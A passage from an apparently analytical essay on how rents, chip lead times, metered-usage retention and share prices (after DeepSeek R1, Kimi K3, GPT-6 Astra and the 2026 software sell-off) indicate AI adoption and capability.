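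The slowdown has several possible causes. Williams suggests that demand for Claude Code may be nearly saturated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points instead to a period when rivals' models were better in practice. Customers may also have started to economise once they had to pay for each token.

Retention after a price rise is a more reliable sign of adoption. A customer who keeps using AI at the full metered rate presumably finds it worth the money, whatever the seller charged before. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so those who stay are mostly doing so by choice. Their token use matters as well, because the programmer in the example would count as a retained customer.

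Such a test needs to account for customers facing the new prices at different times. From June to August, GitHub gave existing business customers $30 of credits with each $19 seat, so they first faced the full price in September. Anthropic moves customers on old contracts to metered terms only when they renew. If those contracts last a year, some customers will not face the new prices until about the start of 2027.

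Even then, one company's customer retention could be a misleading measure of diffusion, because a customer who leaves Anthropic for a cheaper rival is still using AI. Total metered tokens across all the main sellers would be a better measure.

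## Chip lead times in three shortages

When computing ran short, AI companies limited how much flat-fee customers could use. Chipmakers tend to ration by making customers wait. A chip's lead time, the time between ordering and receiving it, can therefore reveal a shortage that isn't reflected in its price.

### Why queues grow while prices hold

In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia's chief executive said the company never sells scarce GPUs to the highest bidder. It keeps to its quoted price however much demand grows, because Huang wants customers to be able to depend on Nvidia. It fills firm orders first come, first served, but may skip a customer whose data centre isn't ready. Huang describes similar dealings with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The two have done business for almost 30 years without a legal contract, on terms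 that sometimes favour one side and sometimes the other.

Nvidia can still charge more for later orders. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which begins early in 2027.

If a maker has *B* chips on order and ships *S* a month, a new customer waits

$$W = \frac{B}{S}$$

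months. Suppose the maker ships 100,000 GPUs a month and has orders for 400,000, so the wait is four months. If customers now order 150,000 a month, the backlog grows by 50,000 a month and the wait gets half a month longer every month. The price stays the same throughout, but the wait shows that demand exceeds supply, and roughly by how much.

However, the wait is slow to reflect a downturn. If monthly orders drop from 150,000 to 110,000, they still exceed shipments, so the wait keeps growing. A shorter wait can also have more than one cause. When the wait falls from ten months to four, the backlog may have shrunk by 60%, or the maker may be shipping two and a half times as many chips. As with GPU rents, telling which happened requires data on quantities.

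### The three episodes

The first row of the table is an average for all kinds of chips. The other two are ranges from analysts and server makers, so the lead times are only loosely comparable.

| Shortage | Longest wait | When it turned | Wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, 2021–22 | 27.1 weeks, May 2022 | June 2022 | About 24 weeks, December 2022 |
| H100, 2023–24 | 8–11 months, late 2023 | By February 2024 | 8–12 weeks, April 2024 |
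| B300, 2026 | 26–40 weeks, November 2026 | Not by late November | – |

The average lead time for all chips comes from Susquehanna Financial Group. It had doubled from 13.6 weeks in May 2020, according to fDi Intelligence, before it began to decline in June 2022 with a drop of one day, as Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Fall by a Day as Companies See Some Relief* reports. Price increases were already slowing by then. Susquehanna's analyst, Christopher Rolland, attributed the decline more to weaker demand than to new supply, and chip companies later cut costs and reconsidered their investment plans. Shorter lead times therefore did reflect a downturn, but they were not an early sign of it. Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022) cites Rolland on slowing demand for phones and PCs when the average had fallen only about two days from its peak. Larger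 drops came later, including eight days in December, according to SemiMedia's *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023).

The H100 shortage was specific to AI. While customers were waiting most of a year for H100s, ordinary computer components took about 14 weeks, according to TechInsights' *Power semiconductor for EV charging*. In February 2024 the bank UBS told clients that the H100 wait had dropped to three or four months, a sign that Nvidia's near-term growth might be peaking. UBS still raised its earnings forecasts for the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. Some large buyers were reportedly reselling H100s, partly because renting from the big cloud companies had become easier (TrendForce, *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach*, 2024).

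Nvidia's revenue kept growing fast after the wait for H100s shortened. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop* reported that the wait was down to 8–12 weeks in April and that demand was still extremely high. Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025 and $115.8 billion for the same quarter a year later. H100 rents, meanwhile, fell until October 2025.

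Waits lengthened again in 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the GPU capacity due to come online before August or September. By September, some Nvidia resellers faced waits of up to a year, according to *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026). In November, the wait for the B300 was up to 40 weeks, according to a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times* cited in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). The wait for the GB300, which combines the same generation of GPU with Nvidia's own CPU, was 14–26 weeks.

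This shortage has affected Nvidia's margins much less than the rents that GPU owners charge. B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's launch, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达B300 GPU交期大幅拉长 消费显卡产能恐遭进一步挤压* (2026). Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in a year. Margins also depend on costs and product mix, but the contrast fits Huang's account that Nvidia doesn't charge what the market would bear.

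Rents and waits can also move in opposite directions. cnyes' *#GB300 新聞* cites SemiAnalysis data showing that B300 and GB300 contract rents fell 10% in November, their first monthly drop, as new supply arrived. Rents had responded to machines ordered months earlier, while the 40-week wait applied to machines not yet built.

### How one bottleneck sets the wait

An AI server is built in several stages. TSMC makes the logic chips, which do the calculating, on silicon wafers. A packaging plant joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the chips in use. Server makers add other processors, networking and cooling, and the buyer needs a data centre with enough power. Huang said one of Nvidia's Hopper systems has 35,000 parts (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

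The slowest stage limits the whole chain. In this invented example, each figure is the number of GPUs a month, in thousands, that a stage can support:

| Stage | At first | After memory makers expand |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 120 | 120 |
| Packaging | 100 | 100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 80 | 130 |
| Servers | 110 | 110 |
| Power | 90 | 90 |
| **GPUs in use** | **80** | **90** |

At first, a new packaging plant would not bring more GPUs into use, because memory is the bottleneck. Memory makers then add enough capacity for 50,000 more GPUs a month, but only 10,000 more go into use because power has become the bottleneck.

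Something like this has happened over the past three years. Packaging was the best-known constraint until Nvidia and its suppliers repeatedly doubled capacity over about two years. By April 2026, Huang considered it "in fairly good shape." SemiAnalysis was by then reporting shortages of HBM and TSMC N3 wafers, and in August Nvidia named memory as its biggest constraint. Packaging could become tight again. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers that reserve packaging, testing and other capacity for 2027 and 2028.

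Huang says no bottleneck in chipmaking lasts more than two or three years, and says he worries more about energy and finding enough plumbers and electricians. But he has an interest in reassuring customers, and Dylan Patel forecasts slow growth in lithography machines up to 2030, which suggests a longer bottleneck. If Huang is right, chip lead times will become less informative. Nvidia may serve other customers before one whose site has no power, so a power shortage could shorten the queue for GPUs while less computing gets installed.

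Lead times can also lengthen for reasons unrelated to demand or capacity. In late November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to halt all server shipments while it rechecked compliance with export rules, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*.

### Double ordering

Long waits give customers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose 100 companies each need 1,000 GPUs, and the chipmaker ships 20,000 a month. The last company should wait five months. But every company places the same order with two server makers and plans to cancel whichever is slower. Orders now total 200,000 GPUs and the quoted wait is ten months, which gives companies even more reason to order twice.

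The maker responds by doubling its output to 40,000 a month. In the first month at the new rate, 40 companies get their GPUs and cancel their spare orders. The other 60 see the queue moving and cancel their spares too. The companies only ever needed 100,000 GPUs between them, so once the maker has shipped 40,000, the order book has fallen from 200,000 to 60,000. Six weeks later everyone has their GPUs, and the maker has twice its old capacity and no orders.

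Researchers have modelled a manufacturer that doesn't know about duplicate orders. In one example reported by MHL News, it builds 20% too much capacity, though the same mistake can also lead it to build too little. Plambeck, one of the researchers, cautions that the model is deliberately simplified.

Customers can order Nvidia's GPUs through several server makers, whose waits differ widely. A systems integrator told Martin that Dell and MSI were quoting 12 to 16 weeks for projects that Supermicro, which had stocked up, could ship in about two. Nobody has published a count of duplicate orders, but Rolland saw over-ordering in the general shortage of 2022, and the resale of H100s in early 2024 suggests that some buyers had bought more than they could use.

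Even modest over-ordering could account for the shortage Nvidia now expects. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August that customers' forecasts implied a doubling of sales next year, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. Analysts expect sales of $411 billion this year, which would put next year's demand at $822 billion and supply at $699 billion. If customers' forecasts are 18% higher than what they will actually buy, demand will match supply.

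### Cisco in 2001

Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, could not build its products fast enough in 2000. Its sales rose 55% that fiscal year, to $18.9 billion. Cisco explains in its 2001 annual report that it built up stocks of components with long lead times and committed to buying more to deal with shortages. The CFO (2001) adds that the aim was to shorten the wait on new orders.

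Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, stood by a forecast of 50% growth until 6 February 2001, and then lowered it only to 30%. He had assured investors that Cisco's systems could predict demand with almost scientific precision, according to Dataquest's *Cisco’s Comeback*. eWeek reported sales of $4.73 billion for the quarter that ended in April, 4% less than a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times (2001) put the fall at 30%, presumably compared with the previous quarter.

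Cisco took a charge of $2.25 billion for excess inventory. The stock did prove surplus. By the end of July the company had used or sold only $138 million of what it had written off. Cisco blamed a sudden drop in demand, which came as the telecoms boom collapsed. Duplicate orders may have made the earlier demand look stronger than it was, but nobody knows by how much, because genuine orders can also disappear in a crash.

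This is the most worrying precedent for using lead times as an indicator. The long waits of 2000 reflected a real shortage, and sales kept rising for a while, but the waits did not indicate that a reversal was coming. Cisco missed it too, even though it could see its own order book. Nvidia is similarly exposed. Shilov puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, more than a year of revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Eastmoney reports that some neoclouds are delaying expansion because financing has become harder to get, and may order fewer GPUs.

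### What a wait can foretell

Lead times are most useful for judging how much computing companies can install over the next few quarters. A company that ordered B300s in late November 2026 could expect them between late May and early September 2027. Until then, if it needs more computing than it has already ordered, it has to rent existing machines or buy from someone with stock. A long queue also protects shipments from a small drop in orders, since the maker can work through its backlog, but this protection is weaker than it looks because some of the orders are duplicates.

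The connection with AI use is weaker. More computing power lets sellers serve more customers, but some of the chips will go to training, and others may sit in a warehouse.

Lead times are an even weaker indicator of what future models will be able to do. It isn't clear whether longer lead times are a good sign. They may mean that people are finding more uses for AI, but they may also force a laboratory to postpone a larger training run. The number of chips also doesn't determine what researchers will discover about training models.

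The fall in H100 waits in early 2024 would have misled anyone who took it as a sign that AI was slowing down. Nvidia's sales kept growing, and progress on Epoch AI's index sped up in September 2024. The H100 wait dropped by about three-quarters in roughly six months, far more than the 11% fall in the average wait for all chips between May and December 2022. Some owners were selling their chips, and H100 rents were falling too, so checking waits against rents would have reinforced the mistake.

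Readers could have avoided this error by checking shipments. TechSpot suggested in February 2024 that Nvidia was either planning for capacity to outgrow future orders or already shipping chips faster than new orders came in. Either would shorten the queue while more GPUs reached customers. That was a reason to expect more computing power for training and running models in 2024. UBS's warning about growth concerned Nvidia's sales, not the models its customers would build.

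## Share prices after DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra

Unlike rents and lead times, share prices should move as soon as a new model changes investors' view of AI's future. Investors' reactions to DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra show how well share prices indicate capability.

### Two similar falls with different losers

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both models came close to the best American ones on benchmarks. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's. An economist at the Bank of Italy, Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how share prices moved around the two dates:

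| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies fell the most. Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 after R1 and only 1.5 points more after K3. The largest losses after K3 were at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese AI laboratories.

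Taboga thinks investors treated R1 as news about the cost of AI. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Outside estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek also charged 96% less per token than OpenAI did for its reasoning model. If a company could build and run a leading model this cheaply, the industry might need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed. Soon afterwards, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) asked in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* how many top chips a state-of-the-art model needs. Meta's small gain fits this reading, since Meta buys chips and would benefit from needing fewer. The figures for DeepSeek's training costs came mostly from DeepSeek itself, and later analyses questioned them.

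Running every test in an index from the company Artificial Analysis cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, which was 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly four times as much as with Grok 4.5. K3 was also the slowest of the six models in Taboga's comparison. He therefore reads its release as news that one more company could supply near-frontier AI at roughly the going price. The news was worst for companies that sold similar models and had little other business. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba and Tencent also publish good open-weight models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and their shares hardly fell.

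This interpretation is plausible, but the contrast between the two sets of companies whose shares fell is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Zhipu and MiniMax weren't listed in January 2025, so their shares couldn't have fallen then. The difference in Nvidia's share price losses is more informative because Nvidia was listed both times.

Other news also affected prices. Both periods fell in an earnings season, when many companies publish their results. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga points out that such events could have exaggerated a release's effect or hidden part of it. For instance, if other news alone would have raised Nvidia's shares by 2% in July, K3 lowered them by about 6.5%, not 4.6%. He does not try to separate the causes and presents the figures as descriptions.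 Averaging over many releases would cancel out much of the effect of unrelated news, but two releases are far too few.

### The delay after R1

On the day it released R1, DeepSeek published benchmark scores showing the model roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. Share prices moved mainly between the market closes on Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January, after outside analyses and the first adoption figures had circulated. By that Monday, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), and Nvidia had lost roughly $590 billion in market value.

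R1's scores were published a week before Nvidia's shares fell, so the share price was a lagging indicator of capability. Investors may have needed the week to check DeepSeek's claims about cost, or they may have reacted to the app's popularity.

Share prices reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately, but Taboga's choice of dates makes the reactions to both R1 and K3 look clearer than they were. He based the periods on market commentary, so R1's starts four days after its release and K3's starts one day before. He acknowledges that the exact boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. An analyst choosing a period before seeing the prices would probably have used the same rule for both releases, and might have missed R1's effect.

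### What happened to demand after R1

GPU rents barely reacted to R1, though they should have fallen soon after its release if it had sharply reduced the need for computing. SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 rate fell only five cents between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. The firm's composite index, which includes spot prices, fell 15% over the same period, but it had fallen 18% in the six months before.

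By March 2026 the one-year rate was higher than before R1's release, even though owners had many more GPUs in service, so demand must have grown. Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. These revenue figures may be unreliable. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that sources told Reuters in November that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into potential accounting issues at Nvidia.

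AI use grew even faster on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models. The last column below is the difference between Taboga's two sets of figures, in trillions of tokens a week.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from four US laboratories | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 |
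| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 |

Total use on OpenRouter rose by a factor of 109 in eighteen months. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI lost much of their share to cheaper rivals, but customers' use of these four companies' closed models still grew nearly fortyfold, measured in tokens. OpenRouter also became more popular, so the figures overstate the growth of AI use as a whole.

Demand for chips did not weaken after Nvidia's shares fell, so an analyst who took the fall as a forecast of a slowdown would have been wrong. The fall may still have been reasonable given what investors knew at the time. If they saw a one-in-three chance that cheap AI would halve Nvidia's future profits, its shares should have fallen by about 17%.

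### The Jevons effect

Taboga attributes the growth in demand to the Jevons effect, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described the effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were helping to increase Britain's use of coal.

Suppose that producing a token takes an amount of computing $c$ and that the price of a token is proportional to $c$. Suppose also that customers buy $Ac^{-\varepsilon}$ tokens, where $A$ is the size of the market and $\varepsilon$, the elasticity, is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. The total computing they need is

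$$C = c \times A c^{-\varepsilon} = A c^{1-\varepsilon}$$

Greater efficiency reduces the need for computing if the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and increases it if $\varepsilon$ is above 1. With a tenfold improvement in efficiency and an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about three times as many tokens and the industry needs 68% less computing. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 32 times as many tokens and the industry needs about three times as much computing. Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because of R1's efficiency were in effect betting on a low elasticity.

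Taboga doesn't estimate the elasticity, and the growth on OpenRouter isn't enough to determine it. If lower prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.2 using Roodman's estimate that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 13 a year, and about 6 using Zhu's estimate that quality-adjusted token prices fell 40% a year. Both are above 1, but an elasticity of 6 is hard to believe, so either prices fell much faster than Zhu found or something else also increased use.

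Better models are the obvious possible cause of the increase in weekly tokens. By 2026 coding agents could do work that no model could have done in January 2025 at any price, and they use many more tokens per task. This is growth in $A$, the size of the market, not a response to cheaper tokens. Lower prices also seem to be only part of the cause because nearly nine-tenths of the increase came between January and July 2026, after Zhu's quality-adjusted price had stopped falling.

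There is some evidence that demand responded to price in the same months. Models from outside the four US laboratories, many of them cheap and open-weight, accounted for 83% of the increase. The Jevons effect therefore probably explains some of the growth, but Taboga's description of it as "Jevons paradox in practice" understates how much improvements in the models contributed.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026. That Sunday, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match an educated adult across all kinds of mental work. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that on Tuesday, when US markets reopened after a holiday, Nvidia fell 2%, while the neocloud CoreWeave rose 15% and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, rose 2%.

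The CoreWeave figure seems to come from the middle of the day. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) Shares Up 11.7%* (Walen, 2026) reports that the shares rose as much as 17% from their previous close and last traded up 11.7%.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra had put OpenAI in the lead for the first time in about a year, which helped companies that depend on it, such as CoreWeave. He thinks traders sell Nvidia shares to buy others with more room to grow. If he is right, the day's prices mainly reflected which laboratory was ahead and gave little indication of how far AI had advanced.

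Roytburg suggests that investors either didn't believe Huang or had already priced in AGI. These are opposite views of AI's capabilities, but Nvidia's shares would hardly react in either case. Huang also had a financial interest in the claim, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out. When Huang made a similar claim in March, Nvidia's shares fell by 0.3%.

Some of Nvidia's loss may have had nothing to do with AI. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 9/8/2026* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 0.6% and the Nasdaq composite 0.3% on the same day because fighting in the war with Iran had raised oil prices. Traders had also been able to respond to Astra itself during Friday's session. Nvidia had gained more than 3% on 2 September, the day before the release, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/2/2026* (2026). Part of that gain could also be due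 to Astra if some investors had anticipated the launch.

A month later, Nvidia's shares rose on news about the same family of models. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Shares Rise After Saying Blackwell Chips Power OpenAI's New GPT-6 Astra* (2026) links the rise to Nvidia's announcement that its chips ran Astra Ultrafast, a version that produces tokens up to eight times faster. The announcement was good news about Nvidia's market position, regardless of what it implied about AI.

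CoreWeave's gain did not last. Its shares lost 25.2% in one week of October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff* (2026). On 12 November, even after rising 13% that morning, they traded at $57.44 (24/7 Wall St., *CoreWeave Climbs 13% as AI Infrastructure Names Rally Together*, 2026), 42% below their level on 8 September. The shares fell even though AI had not become less capable. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 12 points above June's record on Epoch AI's index.

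News about sales seems to have mattered more to these shares. Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave fell in October on reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, not $68 billion, according to *Nvidia, Oracle und CoreWeave fallen* (2026). CoreWeave fell another 12% on 4 December after a report that OpenAI was behind its quarterly sales target. Nvidia fell almost 8% that day, but Deutscher attributes this partly to the company's delay in filing its accounts.

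### Several causes in one price

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that stocks are "a giant pain in the butt" as a gauge of AGI because they reflect so many things. A hypothetical chipmaker shows how good news about AI can leave a share price unchanged. The company sells only AI chips, and investors expect its yearly profit to stay the same forever, so it is worth that profit divided by the yearly return they require.

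| | Before the new model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on AI chips | $500 billion | $650 billion |
| Company's share of the market | 80% | 70% |
| Profit margin | 50% | 45% |
| Yearly profit | $200 billion | $205 billion |
| Return investors require | 10% | 10.5% |
| Value of the company | $2,000 billion | $1,950 billion |

Spending on AI chips rises by 30%, but the company loses 2.5% of its value. Stronger competition offsets most of the extra profit, and a small increase in the required return offsets the rest. An observer who couldn't see the other rows would conclude that the new model was disappointing.

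The higher required return could itself be a result of better AI. Halperin argues that faster economic growth would raise interest rates and make future profits worth less today, so AGI could in theory lower Nvidia's share price. That is one reason he prefers to look at government bonds. He also suggests that AI companies might compete away much of their profit, as Uber and Lyft did, and that fear of dangerous AI could drive investors out of shares.

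Investors also couldn't buy ordinary shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which were all private at the time of these releases. Share prices could therefore show losses at Moonshot's listed rivals, but not K3's effect on Moonshot itself, which was reportedly seeking to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. Taboga includes futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which fell 5.0% and 1.8% after K3, but they traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where low trading volumes can make prices unreliable. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic or both, but these are small parts of much larger businesses.

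Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. On 4 December they rose 4% while most technology shares fell. Deutscher suggests they may have risen because OpenAI had reduced the amount it was trying to raise from investors, which could help its main competitor.

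## Share prices as forecasts of AI adoption

If AI spreads through the economy, it should change the profits of companies that don't make chips or AI models. Some will save money by using AI, and others will lose customers to it. In February 2026 investors sold shares in software, data and IT-services companies because they expected these companies to lose customers to AI.

### The software sell-off of February 2026

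On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. They automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. 卜, in *SaaS末日”幸存者数量惊人！AI冲击七个月后，大量软件公司正在强势复苏*, notes that just four paragraphs about the legal tool were enough to start the selling. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) gives the falls for the following Tuesday, 3 February:

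| Company | Main business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal and tax information | Nearly 18% during the day |
| RELX | Legal and scientific information | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and medical information | About 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |

The S&P 500 fell only 0.8% that day, so the general market explains little of the drop. Security-software shares fell later, after Anthropic introduced a tool for finding security flaws on 20 February. IT-services shares fell on 23 February, amid news coverage of Claude's ability to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still depend on.

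Investors mainly worried that companies might use AI to build their own software instead of buying it, and that they might need fewer staff. Fewer staff would mean lower software sales, because many software companies charge per user. If AI lets a customer do the work of 100 salespeople with 70, the company that sells their software loses 30% of its revenue from that customer.

The S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% from late January to its low in April, according to *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026). For some companies, the decline began long before the plug-ins. Thomson Reuters shares lost about 22% in 2025, and RELX's had been falling since February of that year.

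### Revenue after the sell-off

The falls in share prices have not so far been followed by lower revenue. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue grew 10%, excluding acquisitions and currency changes. Revenue from legal professionals, the customers Anthropic's tool was aimed at, grew 9%, from $721 million to $788 million.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, is a less clear case. Its shares were at one point 43% below their level at the end of 2025. On 27 August they rose 23%, which cut the year's loss to about 4%, according to 鲍 in *Salesforce大涨23%引爆SaaS反弹，华尔街重新押注传统软件*. The results that prompted the jump were modest, with revenue up 11%, but only 6.4% without Informatica, which Salesforce had bought the previous November.

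*Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) says that revenue grew 13% in the next quarter, to $11.6 billion, of which Informatica contributed $470 million. Growth without Informatica was therefore about 9%, faster than in the summer. Yet by early December the shares were down about 27% for the year, according to *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* (刘, 2026). Between August and December, the share price fell while the growth of the business sped up.

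The software sector as a whole recovered. By 6 October the software index was at its highest since November 2025, and analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow 20.6% in 2026, up from the 13.8% they had forecast at the end of March. Security companies, whose shares had fallen in February, were among the biggest gainers. Shares in CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all more than doubled during the year, because customers were spending more to protect themselves as AI spread.

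But a few quarters of revenue can't show that the February prices were wrong. If a company's payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate $g$, the share-price formula simplifies to

$$V = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

where $D$ is next year's payment and $r$ is the return investors require. Suppose $r$ is 9% and investors lower their estimate of $g$ from 5% to 3%. The value falls by a third, which is how much Thomson Reuters had lost in 2026 by 3 February. One further year of growth at the lower rate leaves the payment only 2% below the old forecast. After ten years it is 17% below.

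Contracts delay the evidence further, because customers who want to leave usually have to wait for a renewal date. Recurring payments make up 88% of Thomson Reuters' revenue. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI agents could put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, about 20% of the total. Sunil reports that Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thinks the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data-centre capacity could make AI coding a bigger threat.

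### The same use, different winners

Suppose a law firm pays Thomson Reuters $100,000 a year and decides to have AI review its contracts. If the firm buys the AI from Anthropic and cancels a third of its subscription, Thomson Reuters loses about $33,000. If the firm buys Thomson Reuters' own assistant, CoCounsel, for $20,000, Thomson Reuters gains $20,000 before costs. The firm uses AI for the same work in both cases. Investors who sold the shares in February were betting on the first outcome. Even if they correctly predicted how fast lawyers would adopt AI, they could have been wrong about who would sell it to them.

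The results that three software companies reported on 2 December illustrate how much a company's gain from AI adoption depends on its business model. Snowflake, which stores and processes companies' data, charges by use, so customers who run more AI on their data pay it more. Its revenue rose 43%. Salesforce still earns much of its money per user, and its revenue grew about 9%, excluding Informatica. C3.ai has sold AI applications to businesses for years, but its revenue fell about 29%, and an investor who bought its shares expecting AI use to soar would have done badly.

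Even Snowflake did not keep all the benefit. The gross margin on its main product fell from 76% to 72.6%, partly because AI work is less profitable than its other business.

### AI beta

Too many things affect a single company's share price for it to reveal much about AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) instead looks for a pattern across about 3,400 US companies. It uses records from the marketplace OpenRouter covering 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 2% of current world use.

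For each week they calculated the growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in active users, and combined the three into one "AI factor". (They used the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures the most of the series' joint variation, here 56.5%.) They then estimated how each company's shares moved with the factor over the previous 13 weeks:

$$r_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \beta_i^{AI}\,AI_t + \beta_i^{m}\,r_{m,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

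Here $r_{i,t}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares in week $t$, in excess of the risk-free rate, and $r_{m,t}$ is the same for the whole market. The coefficient $\beta_i^{AI}$ is the company's AI beta. It is positive if the shares tend to return more than their exposure to the market would predict in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast.

Every week the researchers sorted companies into five groups by AI beta and measured the next week's returns. From March 2024 to March 2026, the group with the highest betas beat the group with the lowest by an average of 0.60 percentage points a week. That would compound to about 37% a year before trading costs. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.19 to 1.02 points.

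AI beta may just pick out technology shares, which rose strongly in those years. The table shows the weekly gap after various checks.

| Version | Weekly gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.60 |
| Controlling for high-technology shares | 0.49 |
| Controlling for semiconductor shares | 0.35 |
| Controlling for funds that hold AI and robotics shares | 0.53 |
| Controlling for Google searches about AI | 0.69 |
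| Counting small companies as much as large ones | 0.29 |
| Leaving out weeks with a frontier release | 0.34 |

The gap stays positive throughout, but it is not always statistically significant. When small companies count as much as large ones and returns are adjusted for standard influences, such as company size and recent price trends, the gap shrinks to 0.19 points and loses significance. It also loses significance when the same adjustment is combined with the semiconductor control. The finding applies mainly to large companies over two exceptional years.

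Borri and colleagues also examined 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and 36 by other developers. After a release in the first group, high-beta shares beat low-beta shares by 1.7% within five trading days, or 0.9% after the standard adjustments. Reactions to the other 36 were weaker. The weekly figures suggest that more than half of the total gap arose in release weeks, which made up at most about a quarter of the sample. Together, these results are better evidence than any single release that capability news moves shares, although part of the movement began before the release dates.

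The individual betas are hard to interpret as forecasts of which companies will use AI. AppLovin, an advertising-software company, has the highest average beta in the S&P 500, the vaccine maker Moderna has the lowest, and the chipmaker AMD is among the most negative. Retail is the most exposed industry, while the average for high technology is close to zero. Each estimate uses only 13 weeks of returns, so much of the ranking in any given week must be noise.

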